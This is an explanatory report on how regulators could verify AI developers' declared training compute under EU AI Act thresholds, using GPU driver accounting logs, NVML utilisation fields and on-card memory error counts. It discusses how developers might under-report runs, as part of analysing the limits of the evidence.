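# Verifying compute use in AI training runs from hardware and driver telemetry

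## What does a declaration of training compute claim, and who has to make one?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some laws now impose extra reporting and safeguard requirements on developers whose models exceed a certain number of operations. Developers declare this number themselves, so a regulator, inspector or treaty partner who doubts it needs a way to check it. One possible source of evidence is telemetry, the readings that computer chips and the software around them produce about their own state and activity, such as which programs ran and for how long, how busy the chip was, and how many memory errors occurred.

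Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, but it is easier to observe than a model's internals. Nobody can yet inspect those reliably enough to confirm a developer's claims about the model. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that large training runs need big, conspicuous clusters of chips, that computing resources can be counted, and that few companies own enough of them. The board also warns that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification.

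### The machines and who controls them

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s looks similar but is a unit of speed, the number of these operations per second.

Most of this arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once and were first built to draw images. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers for NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU. Four outside researchers wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and its recommendations are theirs, not the Commission's.

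A GPU sits inside a host computer. Programs on the host reach it through the driver, the software that passes work to the chip and collects its readings. The GPU also runs its own firmware, which the chip's vendor supplies. Anyone with administrator ("root") access to the host can change the driver's settings, restart it, replace it with another version and delete its files. The operator of the machines, who may be the developer or a cloud company renting them out, needs this access to run the data centre. A verifier who reads the driver's records is therefore reading files on a computer that the operator controls.

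### Two ways to reach the number

The hardware estimate starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × duration in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. A run on 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, would perform 5.2×10^25 FLOP in 60 days (5.184 million seconds) at full speed. Real clusters fall well short of that because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language-model training at 20% to 60% of peak. At 40%, the example run would perform 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

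If the developer writes 19% instead, the same chips over the same 60 days come to 9.8×10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold for the EU's heavier duties. The total reaches that threshold at 19.3%, so which side the run falls on depends on the percentage the developer enters on the form.

A claim of 19% might attract attention, since it lies just below the usual range. A developer could make the lie harder to spot by understating both utilisation and run length. A utilisation of 30% and a run of 38 days also give about 9.8×10^24, and neither figure looks odd on its own. Entering the wrong peak speed can also lower the total. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit peak, with the utilisation percentage unchanged, would halve the total. Where one GPU handles work in several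 formats at the same time, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, and accept that this may overstate the compute.

The parameter estimate ignores the chips and starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the forward pass makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 200 billion parameters and 17.3 trillion training tokens would need about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so the example run could have produced it.

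The formula leaves out some work, in particular the part of the calculation that grows with the length of the texts. That seems to matter little at present. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's result of 3.8×10^25 operations with 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation. Some designs need a correction, such as mixture-of-experts models, where only the active parameters count because only part of the network processes any given token.

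When a developer has disclosed everything that both methods need, the results are usually similar, though they can differ by as much as a factor of two. The false 19% in the example is off by a factor of 2.1, only slightly more than the possible difference between two estimates made honestly.

There is also a catch in how developers arrive at the utilisation figure. The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU): the arithmetic that the model's training requires, as a share of what the hardware could have done at peak in the same time. To work it out, a developer takes the tokens processed per second, multiplies by six times the parameter count, and divides by the cluster's peak speed. Put that percentage back into the hardware formula and the chips cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. A hardware estimate that rests on a declared MFU is therefore the parameter estimate in another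 form, and a verifier gains an independent check only if the utilisation comes from somewhere else, such as the chips' own records. (The reading that NVIDIA's software labels "GPU utilisation" is a share of time and not of arithmetic, so it cannot simply take MFU's place.)

### Who has to declare

The most developed rules are in the EU's AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52(1), the developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. This duty still appears on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, the day an amending law came into force.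 The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the amending law as postponing the obligations for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They do not bind providers, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. A provider should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, because it has already planned and allocated the chips by then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider reports it to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider does not have to report anything yet, but it should keep monitoring its actual compute use for as long as the model is in development or on the market.

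Many more providers have to record the figure than have to report it. Article 53(1)(a), reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI, in the institute's copy of the Act, lists what the documentation must contain, including the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. As a rough test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of open-source models can be exempt, but they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk, so whether they have to record the figure can depend on the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

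As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning after the main run and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, exploratory research, the training of helper models, and calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory. Erben and colleagues would also exclude reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

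A GPU does the same kind of multiplication for a training step as for a failed experiment, and its records cover both without distinguishing them. An honest developer's machines will therefore usually have done more arithmetic than it declares, so a gap between the two totals is not by itself evidence of a lie. To interpret the gap, the verifier has to know what the rest of the work was.

The European Commission also accepts estimates that are, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. In the example, a developer who declares 9.8×10^24 FLOP could have used up to about 1.28×10^25, a utilisation of just under 25%, and still be within the margin. Evidence that the chips ran at 22% would suggest that the model crossed the threshold, but it would not show that the declared figure was outside the permitted error. Evidence of 40% would show this, because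 it implies a run of 2.1×10^25 FLOP, for which the lowest figure the margin allows is about 1.6×10^25. The telemetry therefore needn't be exact, but in this case it would have to distinguish 40% utilisation from 25%.

The utilisation figure can be a rough assumption, even in the guidelines. In one worked example, the European Commission takes 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s from a model's published description, multiplies by a peak of 989×10^12 FLOP/s, and assumes 50% utilisation to arrive at 6.5×10^23 FLOP. That is reasonable for illustrating a formula, but in a declaration close to the threshold, the assumed percentage would determine which side the model falls on. The Commission could still set a stricter method under paragraph 5 of Article 53, which, as quoted in *Article 53 obligations for providers of general purpose AI models*, empowers it to lay down measurement and calculation methods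 that make the documentation comparable and verifiable.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers with models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission lists what its AI Office can do from 2 August 2026: request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The office says its first choice is technical dialogue with providers, before it uses these formal powers. The list does not include inspecting the computers that did the training. The office can request a provider's logs, but it relies on the provider to supply them.

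In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It also required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, ten times that of the example cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the 10^26 figure to define the models they cover. The example run would not reach that threshold even at 100% utilisation.

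### What should stand behind the number

Article 52(1) requires information that demonstrates the figure but doesn't specify what would do so. Erben and colleagues list suitable evidence. For the hardware method, the main items are GPU utilisation logs that cover the entire training run, MFU figures, and hardware specifications that give the peak speed at the numerical precision used. A notification sent before training can't contain logs, so they ask for the plan instead: the number and type of chips for each phase, the efficiency the developer expects based on small trial runs, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the assumptions behind the estimate.

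They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and works the same way for any training technique, including those for which nobody has yet written a formula. It also spares the developer from revealing the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which companies guard more closely than their chip utilization. A regulator could also check a rough version of the estimate against public information and cloud providers' records. The annex to the same study is more cautious and recommends making both estimates and taking their harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the lower of the two.

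The argument from secrecy is probably the weakest of the three. A developer can state its MFU without disclosing its parameter count, but a regulator needs the parameter count to recalculate the MFU, and otherwise has to take the decisive number on trust. The method protects trade secrets properly only if someone can measure utilisation from the hardware side. Erben and colleagues write that both methods give approximations and that driver configurations are among the things that can shift the result. When several programs share a GPU, the utilisation reading does not show which of them did the work.

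For very large clusters, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider accepting average GPU participation, average utilisation and total runtime instead of a log for every GPU. Strictly applied, the European Commission's formula requires a separate calculation for each period in which the number of chips stays constant, and the results are then added up. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails roughly every 30 minutes, so the set of working chips keeps changing. At the same rate of failure, the 10,000-GPU cluster in the example would have a breakdown about every five hours, or nearly 300 in 60 days.

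Accepting averages reduces paperwork but provides considerably weaker evidence. To turn 40% into 19%, a developer would need to change only one number in an aggregated report, but would have to fabricate a large body of consistent data across 10,000 separate logs, including their breakdowns and restarts. A possible compromise would be to accept the averages but require the developer to keep the individual logs, so that an inspector could ask for a random sample.

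### Shrinking a run and hiding one

A developer who wants to escape the duties can under-report the size of a run or not declare the run at all. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems, and the evidence needed for each is very different.

A developer that under-reports a run has still named a model, a cluster and a period, so the verifier knows which machines' records to check. Those records are directly relevant to whether the declared 38 days were really 60, or the declared 19% was really 40%.

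If a run is undeclared and uses chips the verifier does not know about, the verifier has no logs to examine. Catching such runs requires other measures, such as identity checks on large customers of cloud companies, registers of big clusters, disclosure of chip sales, satellite images, and protection for employees who report violations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early design for monitoring AI training through its hardware. It relies on logs kept by the chip's firmware, but also on tracking chips through the supply chain, because an actor who can secretly buy chips can leave them out of the count.

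An undeclared run on declared chips falls between these cases. The operator reports all 10,000 GPUs but describes the 60 days as exploratory research, which the EU total leaves out, or as answering users' questions. It could also split the training among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a suspiciously large run. Telemetry may help, but it would have to show what kind of work the chips were doing as well as how much.

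How good the evidence must be depends on who is cheating. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a developer that might gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Imperfect records have some value against such a developer, because a real chance of exposure may deter it. Shavit considers verification both within a country and between states. A national regulator can order companies to keep records and prosecute those that falsify them. Between states, there may be no such authority, and the inspected party may have government hackers. A driver log that is good enough for a national regulator could therefore be almost worthless between states.

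## How do driver settings and accounting logs record what ran on a GPU?

People usually check what an NVIDIA GPU is doing with nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the driver. To report power draw, for example, firmware on the GPU collects a reading from a sensor on the board, and the driver fetches it from the firmware. Programs then get the reading from the driver through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Much of nvidia-smi is built on NVML, according to NVIDIA's manual, and other monitoring programs can call the library directly. The driver, NVML and nvidia-smi all run on the operator's host computer.

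Some of what the driver logs comes from the host computer, not the GPU. The driver records a program's start time using a timestamp from the host's processor, and the program's process ID comes from the host's operating system.

NVML reports settings that somebody has chosen, such as a power cap, as well as momentary readings and running totals. The momentary readings cover a second or less. Utilisation is measured over a sample period of between one-sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product, and average power is measured over the last second. The driver also holds a buffer of recent samples, and NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2024) describes how a program can read it by timestamp on virtualised GPUs. For a longer record, somebody has to collect readings while the work is running. The nvidia-smi tool can repeat a query and write the results to a file, but its default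 interval is five seconds. At that interval, readings with a sample period of one-sixth of a second would cover only about 3% of the time.

Running totals can be read less often because they keep accumulating between queries. They include the number of memory errors since the driver last loaded and the time, in microseconds, that heat or a power cap has slowed the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Change Log* for the library, version 595 added the total time, in seconds, that a GPU has had the driver loaded, which belongs with the records in the board's permanent memory. A running total of energy would be useful for checking a declaration, but the nvidia-smi manual lists only power readings, so anyone relying on that tool has to record power repeatedly and calculate the total energy from those readings.

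### Settings and how long they last

NVIDIA's *Data Persistence* describes three lifetimes for the information the driver manages. Some lasts only while the driver keeps a particular GPU initialised (set up and ready for use). Some lasts until the driver unloads, which usually happens when the machine shuts down. The rest is stored in the InfoROM, a small permanent memory on the GPU board, and survives a reboot.

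On a Linux server with no graphical desktop, the driver typically initialises a GPU when a program opens it and shuts it down when the last program using it closes, according to NVIDIA's *Overview*. Some settings then return to their defaults between jobs, even without a reboot.

**Persistence mode** keeps a GPU initialised while it is idle. Turning it on requires root access and takes effect immediately, but it returns to "Disabled" after a reboot. NVIDIA's *Persistence Daemon* describes a small background program that the company now prefers. The program opens the GPU's device file and then sleeps, so the GPU always has at least one user and the driver never shuts it down. According to its manual page, the program turns on persistence mode for every GPU by default when it starts. Whether it starts at boot depends on how the administrator or the Linux distribution has set up the machine.

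**Accounting mode** logs the programs that use the GPU. It is off by default, only an administrator can change it, and a reboot turns it off. Operators who want a continuous log therefore have to switch it back on after each reboot, probably with a start-up script.

**ECC mode** controls whether the GPU protects its memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs some errors and detects others. Changing it requires root access and a reboot. Until the reboot, nvidia-smi shows both the current mode and the pending one. The new setting stays in the InfoROM until someone changes it again.

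**Clock and power limits** directly affect how much arithmetic a GPU can do. An administrator can lock the GPU's clock to a chosen speed or cap its power at a value between a minimum and a maximum. A chip held at half its normal clock can do at most about half as many operations per second, so a developer might cite such a limit to explain a figure as low as the 19% in the earlier example. According to a guide from SDSU (San Diego State University), assigned clock speeds and power limits are lost when the driver unloads. If a power cap had held the chips back for weeks, the counter for time spent under power capping should be large. The nvidia-smi manual does not specify when that counter resets, which makes a small value harder to interpret.

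**Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** mode partitions one GPU into several smaller ones that can run separate work. Enabling it requires root access. The manual lists a current and a pending state but doesn't specify how reboots affect the mode. According to NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics*, the driver keeps accounting mode "Disabled" on a partitioned GPU, and nobody can turn it on. The ordinary utilisation reading is also unavailable.

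A query returns only the current values of these settings. If an inspector finds accounting mode enabled, the administrator may have enabled it that morning, and a printout of the power limit from June does not show what the limit was in March. An inspector can learn a setting's earlier values only if somebody saved dated copies of them.

### How a program gets into the accounting log

Once accounting mode is on, the driver creates an entry for each program that uses the GPU for calculation or graphics. Monitoring tools get no entry because they don't add to the GPU's utilisation. The driver identifies each entry by process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. It times the program from when it starts CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for computing on GPUs, until the process ends.

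Each entry contains these statistics, which NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_t* defines:

- the start time, and whether the process is still running
- the running time in milliseconds
- GPU utilisation, as the percentage of the process's lifetime in which any work was executing on the GPU
- memory utilisation, as the percentage of that lifetime in which the GPU's memory was being read or written
- the largest amount of memory that the process ever held

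The driver lists a process's running time as zero until the process ends, then records the actual time. During the run, a verifier can calculate the elapsed time from the start time. The accounting log entry has no field for the program's name, its user, the model it trained or the number of operations it performed.

The log keeps entries for finished processes in a circular buffer of fixed size. Once the buffer is full, each new process overwrites the oldest entry. NVML can report how many entries the buffer can hold. If the operating system reuses a process ID, a query for that ID returns only the statistics of the process that terminated last.

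For the example run, the start times and running times in a complete log would be good evidence of whether the chips ran for the declared 38 days or for 60. If the whole job restarts after each of its nearly 300 breakdowns, each of the 10,000 GPUs will have about 300 entries. A verifier would have to add up about three million entries across the cluster without counting the same time twice.

Many of those entries would probably be gone by the time anyone asked for them. The driver holds the log, which isn't stored in the InfoROM, so it disappears when the driver unloads. Rebooting a broken machine erases it, and resetting the GPU or installing a new driver can too. During a two-month run, an honest operator could easily lose part of its log through ordinary maintenance, so an empty log is weak evidence of bad faith.

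NVIDIA's pages differ on when accounting mode switches off. According to *Accounting Statistics*, both the mode and the data are lost when the driver unloads. According to *Data Persistence*, the data lasts until then, but the mode switches off earlier, as soon as the driver shuts down the individual GPU. If *Data Persistence* is right, a server without persistence mode could stop logging after its first job, and if someone later switched accounting back on, the log might have an unexplained gap. Checking persistence mode along with accounting mode is therefore worthwhile, although both checks show only the current setting.

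A regulator could reasonably ask operators to keep accounting on. NVIDIA states that accounting does not reduce GPU performance, so the burden would mostly be switching it back on after reboots and saving the entries before they disappear.

### The fields added in 2026

A lifetime average doesn't show when the work happened. A process that kept the GPU busy for 30 days and then sat idle for 30 has the same 50% average as one that was busy every other second for all 60. Version 610 of NVML added a second form of the accounting query with three more fields, and NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026), last updated on 26 May, includes them. The fields are the number of samples since the process started, a running sum of the utilisation of the GPU's main engine, and a running sum of the utilisation of its memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_v2_t* gives the unit of both sums as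 percent times 100, or hundredths of a percentage point.

A verifier can subtract one reading of a sum from a later one to find the use between them, but a rounded lifetime average makes this calculation imprecise. If a process averages 98% utilisation over 50 days and the GPU is busy for only 40% of day 51, the lifetime average falls to 96.9%, which rounds to 97%. Working backwards from 98% and 97% gives 47% for day 51. However, each figure may be off by half a point, and that error is multiplied by the 50 or 51 days the figure covers, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 97%.

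With the new fields, the verifier needs the sum and the sample count at the start and end of day 51:

average utilisation over the period = increase in the sum ÷ increase in the sample count

If the driver takes one sample per second, the count rises by 86,400 during the day and the sum by 345.6 million. Dividing the sum by the count gives 4,000 hundredths of a percentage point, or 40%. The calculation also works while the process is still running, when the running-time field shows zero.

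The new sum and sample count fields could be quite useful to an inspector who takes readings at intervals during a run. They add much less for an inspector who takes a single reading at the end, because dividing the sum by the count then gives only a more precise lifetime average. NVIDIA's definition of the sample count doesn't give the interval between samples, so a verifier who wants to convert the count into hours has to measure that interval first, for instance from two readings a known time apart. The new fields are also stored in the same log as the old ones, so they are lost if the log is lost.

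### Documented faults

Per-process figures are least reliable when several programs share a GPU. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* says that accounting supports only one process per GPU at a time. Accounting counts CUDA's proxy server, which lets several programs share a GPU, as one process, so the log may not separate those programs. *Accounting Statistics* warns only that on Kepler, a generation of GPUs from 2012, the figures are accurate for just one process at a time. It is therefore unclear how far a verifier can trust the figures when programs share a newer GPU.

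Users report that NVML can misattribute utilisation when programs share a GPU. In *Questions on per-process GPU utilization*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes a test on consumer cards with two programs that kept the GPU busy for 0.2 and 0.3 seconds of every second. When each ran alone, NVML correctly reported 20% and 30%. When they ran together, it reported the combined 50% for one program and 0% for the other. The test queried current utilisation, not the accounting log, but a user in another thread, *How nvmlReturmlDeviceGetAccountingStats figure out gpuUtilization if more than one processes run*, reports that other programs also strongly affect the accounting figure.

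This probably matters little for an honest training run, because large training jobs normally give each GPU a single process. It matters more if an operator runs two jobs on the same GPUs and declares only one, since the log might record the work under the wrong job.

On virtualised GPUs, which let several virtual machines share a physical card, the host computer can't query the accounting log. NVIDIA (2026) also lists a bug in versions 19.0 to 19.5 of its virtual GPU software, still open in April, that causes the log to show a maximum memory use of 0 MiB for some processes, so a verifier might think they did nothing. Memory figures can also be wrong on machines where the operating system manages the GPU's memory, because the operating system often keeps memory allocated after a process ends.

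Utilisation can also be high when no program is running. When the driver starts a GPU with ECC enabled, it cleans the memory, which shows up as heavy use. The cleaning takes only a few seconds, so it would hardly change the total for a long run, but someone looking at isolated samples could mistake it for work.

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, a monitoring tool for clusters, keeps a similar record for each process. NVIDIA's *dcgmDevicePidAccountingStats_v1 Struct Reference* notes that "active" time in this record does not mean that the process was using the GPU. If a program reserves a GPU for a day and leaves it idle, the whole day counts as active time.

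### Copies elsewhere, and other makers' chips

Large operators don't normally rely on the driver's buffer. Monitoring tools query each GPU at intervals and can store the results on another server. Cluster schedulers, the programs that assign jobs to machines, usually keep their own records of each job's user, machines, and start and end times. These records fill in some of what the accounting log lacks and survive when a GPU machine reboots, but they usually still belong to the operator. The records are easier to trust when a developer rents its machines, because the cloud provider may hold a copy that the developer can't edit.

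AMD's management library reports accumulated as well as instantaneous utilisation, which would allow the same kind of subtraction as NVIDIA's new fields. The library can also list the processes running on a GPU, according to AMD's *Process information*, but this list does not record finished processes. It is unclear whether Huawei's or Google's chips have anything comparable to NVIDIA's accounting log.

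The table shows where the main NVIDIA records are kept and how long they last.

| Record | Content | Place of storage | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence mode | Whether an idle GPU stays initialised | Driver | Until reboot at most |
| Accounting mode | Whether the log of programs is on | Driver | Until the GPU shuts down or the driver unloads (NVIDIA's pages differ) |
| Accounting log | Times, utilisation and peak memory for each process | Driver's circular buffer | Until newer entries replace it or the driver unloads |
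| Clock and power limits | Caps on speed and power | Driver | Until the GPU shuts down or the driver unloads |
| ECC mode | Whether memory error correction is on | InfoROM | Until somebody changes it |
| MIG mode | Whether the GPU is partitioned | Not stated in the manual | Not stated in the manual |
| Utilisation samples | Share of time busy in each sample period | Driver's sample buffer | Until newer samples replace them |
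| Slowdown counters | Time for which heat or power limits slowed the chip | Not stated in the manual | Not stated in the manual |
| Error counts since driver load | Memory errors in the current session | Driver | Until the GPU shuts down or the driver unloads |
| Lifetime error counts | Memory errors over the card's life | InfoROM | Life of the board, unless cleared |
| Monitoring and scheduler copies | Saved readings and job records | Operator's or cloud provider's servers | As long as the owner keeps them |

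## What do error counters and other records kept on the card show about past use?

A reboot erases the driver's accounting log, but the InfoROM on the GPU board keeps some records for years, including a lifetime count of memory errors. A card that has worked longer has had more chances for errors to occur, so a verifier might try to estimate past use from the count. This would work only if errors occurred at a fairly regular rate and the card counted them reliably.

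### From a flipped bit to a count

Memory stores data as bits, each either 0 or 1. A cosmic ray, a voltage fluctuation or a faulty memory cell can flip a bit. Error-correcting code (ECC) lets the hardware detect the flip by storing extra check bits with the data. Each check bit belongs to a different group of bits, and the hardware sets it so that the group contains an even number of ones.

A small version has seven bits, with check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 and data bits in the other four. The three groups are positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. Suppose the memory holds 0110011, so that each group has an even number of 1s. If bit 6 flips, the groups that begin at 2 and 4 become odd, while the group that begins at 1 stays even. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the flipped bit, and the hardware flips it back.

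This method fails if two bits flip. If bits 3 and 6 both flip, the groups that begin at 1 and 4 become odd, which wrongly points to bit 5. Designers therefore add one more bit that makes the total number of ones even. A single flip makes this total odd. Two flips leave it even but make some of the groups odd, which shows that the data is damaged and that the hardware can't repair it. A common version uses eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

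NVIDIA's GPUs count corrected and uncorrected errors separately. A corrected error has no effect on the program, whereas an uncorrected one usually ends it. The counters also separate errors in the small, fast memories on the chip (SRAM) from those in the much larger main memory (DRAM). NVIDIA's *nvmlEccSramErrorStatus_v1_t Struct Reference* (2026) lists lifetime subtotals of uncorrected SRAM errors for parts such as the level-2 cache and the processing units, and a flag that shows whether the errors have exceeded a threshold.

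Each error counter has a volatile count, which covers the time since the driver last loaded, and an aggregate count, which covers the card's life. According to NVIDIA's manual, the volatile count can reset every time a compute program runs on a Linux server without persistence mode. A volatile count of zero may therefore cover only the last few minutes.

Some flips never reach a counter. The hardware checks data when it reads it, so a flip leaves no trace if a program overwrites the data first. Counters can also overstate the number of faults, because a permanently faulty cell can produce a new error each time a program reads it. Data-centre GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on error correction for neural networks, explains that recent HBM also repairs many errors before they become visible outside the memory.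 Enough get through that one GPU cluster had a visible multi-bit error every 18 hours. If an administrator has switched ECC off, the GPU detects none of these errors and the counts stop rising.

### What reaches the InfoROM, and what a crash can lose

The InfoROM holds separate sections for error records, power management and a "black box" of operating data. The driver collects the black-box data and writes it to the InfoROM from time to time, which NVIDIA calls flushing. NVML can report when the latest flush happened and how long it took. The manual gives no schedule for flushes or for saving error counts.

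A card's lifetime error count can miss an error if the machine crashes before the driver saves it. In *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer*, Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues studied errors on Titan's 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs. They compared the system's console logs from June 2013 to February 2015 with error counts read from the cards using nvidia-smi. The cards' counts showed fewer double-bit errors than the logs. The researchers suspected that such an error could shut the machine down before the driver recorded it in the card's InfoROM, and the vendor confirmed this.

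Titan's cards date from 2012 and NVIDIA may have fixed the problem since, but it affected the errors serious enough to stop a machine. Some cards also showed more double-bit than single-bit errors over the same period, which is implausible because two flips in the same piece of data should be much rarer than one.

A verifier can compare the card's count with the system log only for uncorrected errors. The logs on Titan left out corrected errors, as did those on Delta, a newer supercomputer at the University of Illinois studied in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025).

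The card also keeps records of repairs to its memory. On older GPUs, the driver "retires" a block of memory, called a page, after one double-bit error or repeated single-bit errors in it. The driver stops giving that page to programs and saves its address in the InfoROM. Since the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, GPUs can remap a faulty row of memory to a spare one. The record shows how many rows the GPU has remapped because of corrected and uncorrected errors, whether a remapping has ever failed, and roughly how many spares each bank of memory has left. An A100 or H100 can remap up to 512 rows.

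Repairs don't correspond one-to-one with errors. On Titan, Tiwari and colleagues found 17 cases in which two double-bit errors occurred in a row with no page retirement between them, and could not tell whether this was intentional or a logging fault. On the H100s in Delta, remapping succeeded after 59% of uncorrectable errors and failed after 33%. A count of remapped rows is therefore at best a lower bound on the number of serious errors.

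### How often errors occur

Titan, which had 18,688 cards, had a double-bit error about once every 160 hours, or once every 3 million GPU-hours. Cui and colleagues found 34 uncorrectable memory errors in 9.6 million GPU-hours on A100s and 24 in 2.1 million on H100s. They inferred these counts from repair events in the system logs rather than reading them from the cards' counters.

| GPUs | Memory per GPU | GPU-hours per uncorrected error | The same, per gigabyte of memory |
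|---|---|---|---|
| Titan (K20X) | 6 GB | about 3 million | about 18 million |
| Delta (A100) | 40 GB | 283,271 | 11.3 million |
| Delta (H100) | 96 GB | 88,768 | 8.5 million |

An H100 in Delta had uncorrected errors about 34 times as often as a card in Titan, but only about twice as often per gigabyte of memory, so most of the difference probably comes from the amount of memory. Titan's figure also includes errors in the chip's registers, which made up 14% of its total. Cui and colleagues also give larger memory as the first explanation for the difference between A100s and H100s. They suspect that the H100's lower signalling voltage and its larger number of memory stacks, which makes cooling harder, also contribute.

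Other comparisons give very different results. *RangeGuard* reports a difference of about 500 times between the error rates of HBM and traditional memory, but cautions that the platforms and workloads differ. A verifier would need an error rate for the same GPU model, preferably from the same cluster.

These rates are also unsuitable for measuring use because their GPU-hours include time when a card was idle. Cui and colleagues calculate GPU-hours by multiplying the average time between errors in the whole system by the number of machines. Average utilisation was around 51% on Delta's A100s and 20% on its H100s, which were still in early deployment, yet the H100s had the higher error rate.

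### A few cards, and the warm end of the cabinet

Corrected errors are much more common than uncorrected ones. Titan had hundreds a day, but fewer than 1,000 of its 18,688 cards ever recorded one, and a small fraction of the cards accounted for almost all of them. When Tiwari and colleagues left out the 50 cards with the most errors, the remaining errors were spread almost evenly across the machine. Some cards seem prone to corrected errors wherever they are installed, so a count in the thousands may reflect a defective card rather than heavy use.

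Location mattered more for double-bit errors. Titan's cabinets each had three cages of GPUs, and the cards in the top cage were on average more than 10°F (about 6°C) hotter than those in the bottom one. Double-bit errors were more frequent in the top cage, and the pattern became stronger when the researchers counted each affected card only once. They suspected that heat was the cause but warned that differences between individual cards make this hard to establish. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, which analyzed over 100,000 years of combined GPU operation, found that the reliability of whole GPUs depended on heat, in ways that closely followed the cooling layout and job scheduling.

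Heat could link errors to use, since a busy chip is warmer than an idle one. In a dissertation that draws on Titan data, Nie connects memory errors with particular workloads, temperature, power consumption and location. But a verifier can't easily separate the effects of these factors. A card near the cold-air inlet might run under heavy load for a year and have fewer errors than a half-idle card at the top of the cabinet.

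Tiwari and colleagues also tested directly whether errors were linked to use. For just over a month, they ran nvidia-smi before and after each job and compared the increase in corrected errors with the amount of GPU memory the job used. The correlation was below 0.5 for both maximum and total memory use. A linear correlation of 0.5 means that memory use accounts for only a quarter of the variation in errors from job to job. Even after excluding jobs that used the ten worst cards, which distort the results, the researchers concluded that memory use had very little correlation with errors.

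Engelmann and co-authors examined the 27,648 GPUs of Summit, a larger and newer supercomputer, and still count double-bit errors among the least understood aspects of reliability in such systems.

### How many errors should the example run produce?

The example run used 10,000 GPUs for 60 days, or 14.4 million GPU-hours. At the error rates from Delta, a run of this size would produce about 51 uncorrected errors on A100s or 162 on H100s. If the developer declares only 38 days, the declared total is 9.12 million GPU-hours, for which the H100 rate predicts 103 errors.

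If errors strike independently and at a known, constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. When 162 errors are expected, the standard deviation is about 13, so about 95% of such runs would produce between 137 and 187 errors. When 103 are expected, the range is 83 to 123. The ranges don't overlap, so under these assumptions the count could distinguish 60 days from 38.

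The error rate is not known that precisely. The H100 figure is based on 24 errors, and a count of 24 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average between about 15 and 36. In the example, the expected number of errors could therefore be from 104 to 241 for 60 days and from 66 to 153 for 38 days, so a count of 130 would be consistent with either period.

It is also unclear how to adjust for load. Delta's cards were idle much of the time, while the example's cards were training around the clock. If errors occurred only while a GPU was busy, the expected number for the example would rise from 51 to about 100 at the A100 rate. At the H100 rate it would rise from 162 to about 810, if the 20% utilisation held for the whole study. At either rate, the true number is probably somewhere between the unadjusted and adjusted figures, which is a wide range.

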